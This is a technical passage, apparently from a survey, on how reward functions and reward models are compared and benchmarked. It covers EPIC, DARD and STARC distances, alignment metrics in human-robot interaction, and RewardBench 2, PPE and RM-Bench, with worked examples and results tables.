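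Razin and colleagues confirmed this using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on pairs of correct and incorrect routes. On new networks, the implicit reward scored the correct route higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward, but the policy behind the implicit reward never generated a correct route.

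This weakens part of Swamy and colleagues' argument. They used the generation-verification gap to explain both why implicit rewards are less accurate and why two-stage training produces better policies. Razin and colleagues accept that the gap may still explain the difference between policies, because a policy has to generate its answers. Their results suggest an additional cause, which is that a policy trained with DPO may learn to favour the wording of the preferred responses more than their meaning.

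## Measuring the distance between reward functions

Researchers usually evaluate a learned reward by training a policy on it and measuring how well the policy does under the true reward. This takes a lot of compute, and a poor result could come from either the reward or the training. A good result can also hide errors in the reward. Suppose the true reward ranks three answers A, B, C, and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained policy still answers A, so the error shows only when A is unavailable and the policy answers C. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses a case like this to argue for comparing the two rewards directly, without training a policy.

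### Why subtracting rewards misleads

A useful distance has to ignore differences that don't affect behaviour. One of these is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where Φ(s) is the potential of state s. Designers use shaping to give an agent earlier feedback without changing which policy is best.

For example, a robot can leave a building through a left or a right room. The original reward function gives 4 for leaving through the left room and 1 for the right. If the rooms have potentials of 4 and 1, the start and the exit have potentials of 0, and there is no discounting, the shaped reward function gives the same amounts one step earlier. A third reward function swaps the original amounts for the two rooms.

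| Step | Original | Shaped | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to left room | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Left room to exit | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Start to right room | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right room to exit | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The shaped reward gives each route the same total as the original, while the swapped reward sends the robot the wrong way. But if we subtract each one from the original step by step and take the square root of the summed squares, the shaped reward is farther from the original (5.8) than the swapped reward is (4.2).

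Scale also makes subtraction a misleading measure of the distance between reward functions. Multiplying a reward function by 100 produces a large difference but leaves the order of policies unchanged. Rewards of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 differ only slightly from rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, even though the second set reverses the order. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) raises this objection to an earlier study that measured errors in learned rewards by subtraction.

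### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues' measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), starts by putting each reward in a standard form that removes shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for an action and two states drawn independently at random. The formula adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′, subtracts the average reward for leaving s, and subtracts a constant. The potential of s lowers the reward for this step and the average for leaving s by the same amount, so it cancels. The potential of s′ cancels similarly.

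EPIC then takes a sample of steps, known as the coverage distribution, and calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards. Correlation ignores offset and positive scale. The distance is

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

It runs from 0 for perfectly correlated rewards to 1 for opposite ones, and uncorrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart.

Suppose one prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. Nothing follows the response, so putting a reward in standard form only shifts its scores by a constant. Rewards of (2, 1, 0) and (20, 10, 0) have a correlation of 1 and a distance of 0. For (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), subtracting the mean gives (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 0). The products of their matching entries add up to 1, and the squares of each add up to 2. The correlation is therefore 1/2 and the distance is 0.5, although both rewards rank A first.

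Gleave and colleagues first tested EPIC on pairs of reward functions whose relationship they already knew. In one task, an agent accelerates left or right along a line and earns a reward for being near the middle. EPIC gave a distance of less than 0.001 between this reward and an equivalent, shaped version of it. Two simpler measures gave distances of 0.56 and 0.58 for the same pair. One correlates the total rewards of whole runs, and the other searches for the closest equivalent reward.

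They then learned rewards for a maze in several ways, measured each learned reward's distance from the true reward, and trained policies on each learned reward. They calculated the distances using steps from a policy that acts at random, an expert policy, and a mixture of the two. The returns are average totals under the true reward, so higher is better.

| Reward used for training | Distance, random steps | Distance, expert steps | Distance, mixture | Return, same maze | Return, wall moved |
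|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Fitted to demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Fitted to demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

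Among the learned rewards, those with a small distance produced good policies, even after the wall moved. The method that learned from demonstrations also trains a policy alongside each reward, and these policies scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze. New policies trained on the same rewards did badly, so anyone who checked only the first policies would have wrongly concluded that the rewards were fine.

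Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to make the distance misleadingly small. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Random and expert policies rarely go there, so the distance measured with either policy is almost zero, but a policy trained on the Mirage reward goes straight to that spot. The mixture visits the spot often enough for the distance to reflect the difference.

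The coverage distribution affects the distance even with three responses. The distance between (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) is 0.5 when A, B and C are equally common in the sample. If A makes up 2% of the sample and B and C 49% each, the distance is 0.92, because the sample is then mostly B and C, which the two rewards rank in opposite order.

### Steps that can never happen

EPIC's standard form samples states independently, so it needs reward values even for impossible steps, such as jumping straight from one room to another. This is deliberate, because a step that is impossible in training may be possible later. In one grid example, two reward functions favour the same route if every move succeeds but different routes if the agent can slip, and EPIC measures the distance between the two functions as 0.27.

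However, a learned reward is trained without data on impossible steps. Suppose a network learns the shaped reward on every real step in the building example but returns 0 for every impossible step, as the original reward does. The network's reward and the original reward lead to identical behaviour. But if the standard form draws the four places with equal probability and the correlation weights the four real steps equally, the EPIC distance between them is 0.74, slightly more than between unrelated rewards.

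Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, address this with the dynamics-aware reward distance (DARD). It uses a model of the environment to choose the steps in the standard form:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

Here S′ is a state the agent could reach from s, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. The rest of the method is the same as EPIC. In the building example, if the robot picks either room with equal probability, both rewards have a standard form of 1.5 for going left, −1.5 for going right and 0 for the last step, so the DARD distance is 0.

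In one of Wulfe and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. A policy trained on a reward fitted directly to reward values earned a return of 12.0, against 9.6 for one trained on the true reward. The fitted reward's distance from the true reward was 0.69 under EPIC and 0.03 under DARD. In a robot arm task, policies scored 82.3 when trained on a reward fitted to values and 32.8 when trained on one fitted to comparisons. EPIC nevertheless placed the reward fitted to comparisons slightly closer to the true reward (0.165 against 0.182). DARD ranked the two correctly, with distances of 0.050 for the reward fitted to values and 0.064 for the one fitted to comparisons, but this small gap gives little indication of how much worse the policies trained on the second reward performed.

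DARD needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment and assumes the environment won't change much. Wulfe and colleagues also found that it works poorly when nearby steps all earn similar rewards, as happens when a robot acts many times per second, because noise in the learned reward then dominates. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) modifies the standard form to handle samples that contain only a few of the possible steps.

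### Bounding regret in both directions

The purpose of a distance is to indicate how much a developer could lose by optimising the wrong reward. Here regret means the average true reward lost by using a policy that the other reward favours. Gleave and colleagues prove an upper bound for EPIC. If π*_A and π*_B are the best policies under rewards R_A and R_B, and G_A is average total reward under R_A, then

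$$G_A(\pi^*_A) - G_A(\pi^*_B) \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

K is large if the coverage distribution assigns little probability to steps that the two policies take. The regret goes to zero as the distance does. At realistic distances, though, the bound is not very informative. K is at least 1, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the bound multiplies the distance by at least 1,600 times the size of the reward.

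Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that the bound compares the loss with the size of the reward, rather than with how much of the reward the agent can affect. For example, an agent presses a left or a right button, and then a fair coin lands. Two reward functions both give 100 for heads and −100 for tails, whichever button the agent pressed, but one adds 1 point for the left button and the other adds 1 point for the right. Over the four combinations of button and coin, the two rewards are almost perfectly correlated, with an EPIC distance of 0.005. But the agent can affect only the 1 point for the button, and it loses that whole point if it optimises the wrong reward.

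STARC, short for standardised reward comparison, is a family of measures that avoid this problem. They remove potential shaping and also redistribution, which moves reward between an action's chance outcomes without changing the average. One way to do this is to replace each reward with the action's advantage under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. Another is to take the equivalent reward c(R) with the smallest sum of squares. Skalse and Abate use the second version, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

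$$d(R_1,R_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \frac{c(R_1)}{\lVert c(R_1)\rVert_2} - \frac{c(R_2)}{\lVert c(R_2)\rVert_2}\right\rVert_2$$

If the standardised reward is zero everywhere, the division is skipped. For three equally weighted responses, this formula gives the same distances as EPIC. In the coin example, the chance payments average out and the distance is 1. STARC distances are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

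Skalse and colleagues ask for two properties. Write J₁ and J₂ for a policy's average total reward under R₁ and R₂, and range(J₁) for the gap between the best and worst values of J₁. A measure is sound if there is a constant U such that, for any two policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\cdot \text{range}(J_1)\cdot d(R_1,R_2)$$

It is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) has

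$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\ge\; L\cdot \text{range}(J_1)\cdot d(R_1,R_2)$$

Soundness means that a small distance rules out a large loss. Without completeness, the distance could be large even when the loss is small, and a developer might discard a good reward function.

| Measure | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | No, though it bounds regret relative to the size of the reward | No |
| DARD | No proof either way | Not in every environment |
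| STARC | Yes | Yes |

Any two measures with both properties agree up to constant factors, so Skalse and colleagues argue that there is little room to improve on STARC. Gleave and colleagues pointed out that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment, because in some environments actions make no difference. STARC avoids this problem by measuring distance for a specific environment, so unlike EPIC, it does not cover unknown environments. The proofs also require finite numbers of states and actions.

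In tests on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC measure. These rewards were not learned from data, so the test does not cover the errors on impossible steps that DARD was designed to avoid. Estimating STARC is harder in larger environments. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it as 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the correct value is 0. The estimates still ranked the alternatives in the expected order, with the opposite reward furthest away at 1.71.

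*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) casts doubt on using EPIC distance to predict a policy's performance. It studied methods that revise a reward over several rounds to improve the policy trained on it. The policies improved, but the rewards did not get closer to the benchmark's own reward. The rank correlation between EPIC distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on one set of robot tasks and +0.08 on another. The paper measured distance on steps from a competent policy, the kind of narrow sample that Gleave and colleagues warn against. The result is also compatible with EPIC's theory, which doesn't rule out a distant reward that produces a good policy.

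### Measures used in human-robot interaction

Researchers who teach robots people's preferences often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the length of a path and how jerky it is. In simulations, they know the simulated user's true weights. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, reviewed how the field scores learned weights and found two main classes of measure. Parameter-based measures compare the learned weights with the true ones. The most common, alignment, is the cosine of the angle between them. Reward-based measures find the best path under the learned weights and calculate its reward under the true weights.

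Wilde and Alonso-Mora use a simple navigation task to show that both parameter-based and reward-based measures can mislead. The user weights path length and jerkiness equally (0.5, 0.5). Estimates of (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) both have an alignment of 0.98, so a parameter-based measure rates them equally. With one destination, the first estimate loses 0.08 of reward compared with the best path and the second loses 0.52. With another destination, the first loses 0.17 and the second loses nothing. Testing only the first destination would therefore favor the estimate that does worse on the second.

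They also prove two worst-case results. First, the loss of reward has no upper limit unless the alignment is exactly 1. Second, learned weights that are even slightly short of optimal in training earn almost none of the available reward on some test problems. The first result doesn't contradict STARC's upper bound, which applies to a single environment and measures the loss relative to the reward at stake there.

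To see how common these failures are, Wilde and Alonso-Mora compared randomly chosen weights in three simulated tasks: navigation, driving and serving drinks. The average correlation between alignment and reward was between 0.41 and 0.45. Rewards in training and test problems had average correlations of 0.44 for navigation, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for serving drinks. Because they drew the estimates at random rather than learning them, these results may not reflect the errors real algorithms make. Testing on several problems is the obvious remedy for the second failure, though it can't rule out a bad result on a new problem.

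### Why these distances are little used for language models

Most uses of these measures require a known true reward, which is available in simulated tasks but not in open-ended conversation. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends them for data sets that include true rewards. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists EPIC-like distances and STARC among the ways to evaluate a reward function, but no published work seems to have measured text reward models with EPIC, DARD or STARC.

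The closest applications are to models that score images. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a simpler EPIC formula for tasks in which the true reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. In *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning moved the models closer to the true reward in every environment tested. Both studies had a true reward to compare with, as did *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which used EPIC for simulated robots.

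Developers could still measure the distance between two learned reward models. Gleave and colleagues suggest using these distances to group models, reasoning that a result several methods reach independently is more likely to be right. But much of EPIC is unnecessary for a chatbot that gives one reply. The only shaping left is a constant for each prompt, so EPIC amounts to subtracting each prompt's average score and correlating what remains. Treating every token as a step would bring back the problem of impossible steps, since EPIC would require a reward for jumping from a half-written email to an unrelated poem.

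Subtracting each prompt's average score has a large effect on real scores. *Poolwise* (2026) estimated that between 34% and 64% of the variation in six reward models' scores on one data set came from differences between prompts. For human ratings of the same data, the share was about zero. Correlating raw scores could therefore make two models look similar because they favour the same prompts, even if they disagree about the responses. On a related data set, however, the models' average score for a prompt correlated with people's average rating at between 0.40 and 0.58. *Poolwise* found these averages useful for selecting responses across prompts, but EPIC's standard form would remove them.

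Two rewards at zero distance can also produce different policies under RLHF, because the scale of the reward matters. With β = 1 and the usual reference policy, the optimal policy answers A 53% of the time under rewards of (2, 1, 0) and more than 99.9% of the time under (20, 10, 0). To measure the distance, the developer has to choose a sample of responses, and training can move the policy towards responses that are rare in that sample, as with the Mirage reward.

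*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used a simpler measure to compare text reward models. It compared how the models ranked one-token answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two models rank the same way minus the share they rank differently. For the rewards (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), τ is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Kendall's τ needs no true reward and doesn't depend on the models' scales, which differed greatly, but it also ignores how much better one answer is than another. The comparison suggested that reward models inherit idiosyncratic biases from the language models they are built on, so agreement between two reward models is weaker evidence that either is right if they share a base model.

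## How reward-model benchmarks are built and scored

Open-ended conversation has no known true reward, so researchers test text reward models on individual responses. They collect several responses to each prompt, establish which one is correct or better, and count how often the reward model gives that response the highest score. This accuracy is unaffected by the offset and scale of the scores, but it depends on which responses the researchers collected, how they decided which was better, and how they turned each model's output into a choice.

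### One item from prompt to score

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six domains. One prompt combines a question that somebody typed to a chatbot, "What's the root meaning of politics", with a constraint the researchers added, that every sentence of the answer should end with an emoji. The researchers collected answers from a language model and ran a program to check whether each one met the constraint. The finished item contains one answer that does and three that don't. All four come from the same model. If they came from several models, the item could compare a poor answer that meets the constraint with a good one that ignores it.

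A reward model reads the prompt with one answer at a time and scores each answer. Suppose the correct answer scores 3.1 and the three wrong answers score 3.4, 2.8 and 1.0. The reward model gets no credit for this prompt because a wrong answer scored highest, even though the correct answer outscored the other two. Random guessing would pick the correct answer 25% of the time.

Five of the six domains use this rule, but they establish the correct response in different ways.

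| Domain | Prompts | Correct response | How the researchers established it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Contains no factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Meets an added constraint | A program checked it |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the right answer | Majority vote among sampled answers, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a harmful request | GPT-4o applied written rubrics, then a manual check |
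| Focus | 495 | Answers the user's question | The wrong responses answer an altered question |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several right answers | Manual check |

In the Factuality domain, a response is labeled correct or incorrect based on agreement between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed and spot-checked the rest. A reward model that penalizes an error both models missed will lose the point.

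The Ties domain covers questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. A reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one. It also earns credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose it gives red 9, green 6, violet 4 and brown 3. The order is correct, but red is 5 points above violet, while violet is only 1 point above brown. A policy trained on these scores would gain more by switching from violet to red than from brown to violet, so it would mostly learn to answer "red" every time.

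The final score is a plain average of the six domain scores. Because the domains differ in size, one item on precise instruction following counts about three times as much as one Focus item. The Ties domain can also change the ranking. PGRM, a reward model from Databricks, beats Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B by 80.0 to 78.4 overall, but without Ties it would lose by 78.2 to 79.5.

### What RewardBench 2 changed

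Nathan Lambert and colleagues released the first RewardBench in 2024. It contains 2,985 prompts, each with one preferred and one rejected response, according to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). The prompts fall into four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Many come from tests that developers also use on finished language models. If a reward model and the policy trained on it both do well on the same prompts, this may be because those prompts were in the training data.

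Malik and colleagues therefore took about 70% of their prompts from unreleased chatbot conversations. They checked all the prompts against twenty widely used language-model tests and made sure none overlapped. The Safety prompts still come from an existing data set.

Using four responses instead of two lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25% and widens the gap between strong models and chance. It also makes the test harder, even if the responses are no more difficult to tell apart. A model that gets 90% of pairwise comparisons right would rank the correct response above all three wrong ones only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. The format may therefore account for some of the drop of 20 points or more that leading models show on the new test.

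A reward model's score can also depend on which language models wrote the benchmark's responses. Malik and colleagues had reward models score eight language models' answers to 977 prompts, and found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they are built on. A test with responses from only one or two models could therefore give an advantage to reward models from the same family. RewardBench 2 uses responses from 20 models.

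There is some evidence that developers tuned their reward models to the first RewardBench. Among 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, scores on that test and on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was weaker among other developers' models, which Malik and colleagues read as a possible sign of such tuning. The weaker correlation could have other causes, such as a narrower range of scores.

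Two of their own models, trained from the same language model with the same settings, provide similar evidence. One learned only from the Skywork data, 80,000 comparisons that its developers selected to produce high scores on existing benchmarks. The other also learned from 270,000 comparisons from the Tülu project. The Skywork-only model scored higher on the old test (87.1 to 85.9) and lower on the new one (65.8 to 68.0). The gaps are small, but one could expect this effect from data chosen for older benchmarks.

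### Checkable answers and human votes

RewardBench 2 relies on answers that are objectively right or wrong. Frick and colleagues used both such answers and human votes in their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), and kept the two kinds of evidence separate.

The human part contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena. The votes cover 20 language models and more than 121 languages. Frick and colleagues calculate a reward model's accuracy as the share of votes, excluding ties, in which it gives the higher score to the answer the visitor chose. They also use the reward model's choices to rank the 20 language models, and compare this ranking with the one from the visitors' votes. A reward model can do well on the second measure despite making many errors on individual answers, as long as the errors don't consistently favour particular language models.

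The correctness part of the benchmark uses five existing tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Four language models each answered the selected prompts 32 times, and the tests' own checkers marked the answers. The researchers discarded prompts that a model almost always got right or almost always got wrong, because these gave a reward model little to choose between. This left 2,555 prompts with 32 marked answers each.

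With 32 answers per prompt, researchers can test how a reward model's accuracy changes as it chooses from more answers. They apply best-of-N sampling to a random K of the 32 answers, record whether the chosen answer is correct, and repeat this for every K from 1 to 32 to produce a curve. A perfect reward model's curve rises with K because a larger sample is more likely to contain a correct answer. But a larger sample is also more likely to contain a wrong answer that a flawed model overrates, so its curve can rise and then fall. If accuracy climbs to 60% at K = 8 and drops to 50% at K = 32, PPE reports both figures, while a test with one pair per prompt would miss the drop.

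The same data also provide pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. A baseline that judges by length picked the correct answer in 46% of these pairs on average, and in 31% of the coding pairs. Two dedicated reward models also did worse than chance on coding, at 44% and 49%.

Checkers can mark thousands of answers without an annotator's opinion, but only on tasks where a program can verify the answer. Malik and colleagues also object that this part of PPE reuses tests that developers apply to finished models. Votes cover any request people make, but they reflect what those visitors happened to prefer, and most come without an explanation.

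Across the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.89 with accuracy on PPE's human votes. Much of this correlation comes from three very poor models included as controls. Without them, the correlation in the published scores is only about 0.46. The other 14 models range from 50 to 73 on RewardBench 2 but only from 59.5% to 63.5% on the human votes. One control reached 62.2% on the votes, higher than several models that scored over 60 on RewardBench 2. Accuracy on the human votes therefore varies little between reward models that differ greatly in how well they recognise correct answers.

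### Separating style from substance

A reward model can pass many tests by favouring long, neatly formatted answers, because the preferred answers often come from stronger language models, which tend to write that way. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, give an example with three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat. A correct answer, saying the cat illustrates quantum superposition, got a reward of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the reward only to 4.47. A longer answer with the same error got 4.66.

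RM-Bench covers chat, code, mathematics and safety. In most cases, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect response, so a reward model can't score well just by favouring the output of a stronger language model. Each response has three versions: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with headings and lists. Every version of the correct response is compared with every version of the incorrect one, which gives nine comparisons per prompt.

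In three of the nine comparisons, the correct and incorrect responses have the same style, and accuracy on these is called "normal" accuracy. The correct response has the more elaborate style in another three ("easy"), and the incorrect response has it in the last three ("hard"). A reward model that always favoured the more elaborate response and guessed when the styles matched would score 100% on easy, 50% on normal and 0% on hard comparisons.

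Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model overall in 2024, scored 89.0%, 74.7% and 46.6%. On hard comparisons in mathematics and code, it favoured the right answer only about 30% of the time.

A reward model with high hard accuracy may still be influenced by style. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones, which suggests that it favours plainer responses. The gap between easy and hard accuracy is therefore more informative than either figure alone. The benchmark also doesn't fully control for length. Among detailed plain-text chat answers, the incorrect ones averaged 406 tokens and the correct ones 351, so a preference for longer answers can lower normal accuracy too.

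### Putting unlike scorers on one test

These benchmarks suit models that give each response a number. Other scorers produce something else, which researchers have to convert into a choice.

| Scorer | Output | Conversion | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | A number for each response | The highest number wins | The size of the gaps, except in Ties |
| DPO implicit reward | A log-probability ratio | The highest ratio wins | The size of the gaps |
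| Language model that rates | A grade, such as 1 to 10 | The highest grade wins | Differences smaller than one grade |
| Language model that chooses | The best of two or four | It must name the correct one | The reasoning, and the order of the rest |
| Rubric scorer | A verdict on each criterion | The highest total wins | Which criteria a response failed |
| Checker | Pass or fail | A pass beats a fail | Differences between two passes |

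Computing DPO's implicit reward requires the reference policy. When developers haven't released it, testers sometimes use the trained policy's probability alone. Liu and colleagues measured the effect on models with 13 billion parameters, using four sets of training data. The table gives average accuracy on RM-Bench.

| Training data | Scalar reward model | Implicit reward | Implicit reward without the reference policy |
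|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 60.1% | 62.1% | 54.4% |
| Stack Exchange | 56.9% | 59.9% | 53.6% |
| Nectar | 54.1% | 58.8% | 44.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 52.2% | 57.5% | 47.8% |

The implicit reward is the better scorer only when the reference policy is available. This is probably because raw log-probability tends to favour short, predictable text, and dividing by the reference probability corrects much of that bias. Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiments suggested the opposite.

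The ranking also depends on the benchmark. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models can follow different users' stated preferences. On its pairs, the Tülu 3 project's scalar reward model was right 62.7% of the time, and the project's 8-billion-parameter DPO model was right 55.4% of the time.

Language models that act as judges can be scored in the most ways. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues tried two methods. In one, the judge saw all four responses and named the best. In the other, it rated each response separately from 1 to 10. Judges often gave several responses the same rating, so a judge earned half a point if the correct response tied for first with one other, and a quarter if all four tied. Each judge's published score is the better of its two results. This avoids penalising a judge for an unsuitable format, but it gives judges two attempts where scalar models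 get one.

Zhou and Li used one language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to judge responses in four ways. The model was right on 66.8% of pairs when the score was the probability of a particular output token, and on 61.3% with a second method based on token probabilities. Judging the responses as a list gave 58.2%, and rating them one at a time gave 43.8%. The last figure is below chance, probably because the ratings often tied and Zhou and Li count a tie as an error. This general-purpose model outperforms the Tülu 3 reward model with the first method and does worse with the other three.

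The wording of the judging prompt can matter as much. On PPE's pairs of correct and incorrect answers, Claude 3.5 was right 68% of the time with the prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark and ranked second among the 16 entries. With the prompt from the AlpacaEval benchmark, it was right 59% of the time and ranked below several reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Rubric scorers and checkers are harder to fit into a general benchmark. A rubric scorer has to combine its verdicts on several criteria, and the weights can decide which response scores higher. If one response meets four of five criteria and another meets three, equal weights favour the first, even if the criterion it fails is the only essential one. Separate scores also don't always measure separate qualities. Liu and colleagues examined a 340-billion-parameter reward model that scores correctness and verbosity separately.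 Its correctness scores clearly distinguished good from bad responses in the safety domain, but the scores for good and bad responses overlapped heavily in mathematics and code.

A checker can't score most prompts. The program that looks for emoji would get full marks on the item about politics, because it defined the right answer, but it can't judge whether a historical claim is true. Averaging a checker's results over all six domains would therefore be meaningless. It makes more sense to compare a checker with other scorers only on the prompts it was written for, using labels that people assign independently.

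### Scalar and generative reward models

A generative reward model writes a critique of the responses before it chooses one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares such models with scalar reward models on seven benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. The paper's model, RM-NLHF, learns from human-written critiques as well as human choices.

| Model | Type | Parameters | Average accuracy |
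|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | Scalar | 8 billion | 65.7% |
| URM | Scalar | 8 billion | 67.7% |
| Skywork-Reward | Scalar | 8 billion | 68.7% |
| INF-ORM | Scalar | 70 billion | 71.8% |
| RM-R1 | Generative | 7 billion | 57.6% |
| RRM | Generative | 7 billion | 58.9% |
| RM-NLHF | Generative | 7 billion | 63.4% |
| RM-R1 | Generative | 32 billion | 70.4% |
| RRM | Generative | 32 billion | 70.1% |
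| RM-NLHF | Generative | 32 billion | 73.0% |

The paper reports an average of 64.8% for the smaller RM-NLHF, but the model's seven scores average 63.4%. With either average, all three scalar models with 8 billion parameters score higher than all three generative models with 7 billion. The 32-billion-parameter versions of the generative models score 9 to 13 points higher than the 7-billion versions. The only large scalar model scores 3 points higher than the best small one.

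Wang and colleagues conclude that generative reward models benefit more from size than scalar ones do. Their comparison doesn't isolate size, because the small and large scalar models come from different developers and learned from different data. Malik and colleagues test the scalar half of the claim more cleanly, by training scalar models from Llama 3.1 Instruct on the same data at two sizes. The gains were again modest. The best RewardBench 2 score rose from 72.8 with 8 billion parameters to 76.1 with 70 billion, and from 68.2 to 72.2 with Tülu models.

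Much of the generative models' improvement was already present before they were trained as judges. The underlying language models averaged 52.1% with 7 billion parameters and 66.7% with 32 billion, a gain of 14.6 points. A generative judge uses the language model's ability to reason about an answer, so it should improve as that ability does. RM-NLHF may also have an advantage on two of the seven benchmarks because its training data include their accompanying training sets.

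The lead of small scalar models over small generative models varies by benchmark. It is largest on RewardBench 2, where URM and Skywork-Reward score about 80% and the small generative models score between 47% and 58%. On WritingPreferenceBench, a test of creative and other writing, the small RM-NLHF model scores 55.2%, higher than all three small scalar models.

The RewardBench 2 results also show how scoring can reverse a ranking. Malik and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 79.5 and URM 73.9, while Wang and colleagues report 71.2 for Gemini and 80.0 for URM. Wang and colleagues list the benchmark's domains without Ties and may have weighted every item equally. Dropping Ties and weighting the original domain scores this way gives 80.1 for URM, almost exactly their figure, but 80.4 for Gemini. These changes can therefore explain URM's higher score but not Gemini's lower one, which probably comes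 from the prompt or from how they presented the four responses to the judge, since their method is built around choosing between two.

A judge with only two options can also choose correctly for the wrong reason, which accuracy does not detect. Wang and colleagues compared the judges' critiques with critiques that people had written for the same pairs. When the judges chose correctly, their critiques still missed people's main points 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for the 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. Gemini 2.5 Pro also decided whether the critiques matched. In a check on 49 critiques, comparisons of this kind agreed with manual labels between 80% and 94% of the time, depending on the measure. These errors may not matter to a developer who uses only the judge's choices, but they matter if a policy will use the critiques to revise its answers.

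### The best published scores

In Malik and colleagues' 2025 results, the scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest RewardBench 2 score, 84.1. It scored 98.4% on Focus and 96.7% on Safety, which leaves little room for improvement in those domains. Precise instruction following is harder. The same model leads with 66.3%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 61.9%, and many otherwise strong models score below 45%. GPT-5 reached 83.4% in 2026 under Wang and colleagues' scoring, which differs from Malik and colleagues'.

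The best results in the original papers for the other two benchmarks, from 2024, are 70.1% on RM-Bench and 69% on PPE's pairs of correct and incorrect answers. All these results predate the strongest language models of late 2026, so they probably understate how well current models can judge. Wang and colleagues left both benchmarks and the first RewardBench out of their comparison because the models they tested might have seen the data.

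### When the right answer depends on the user

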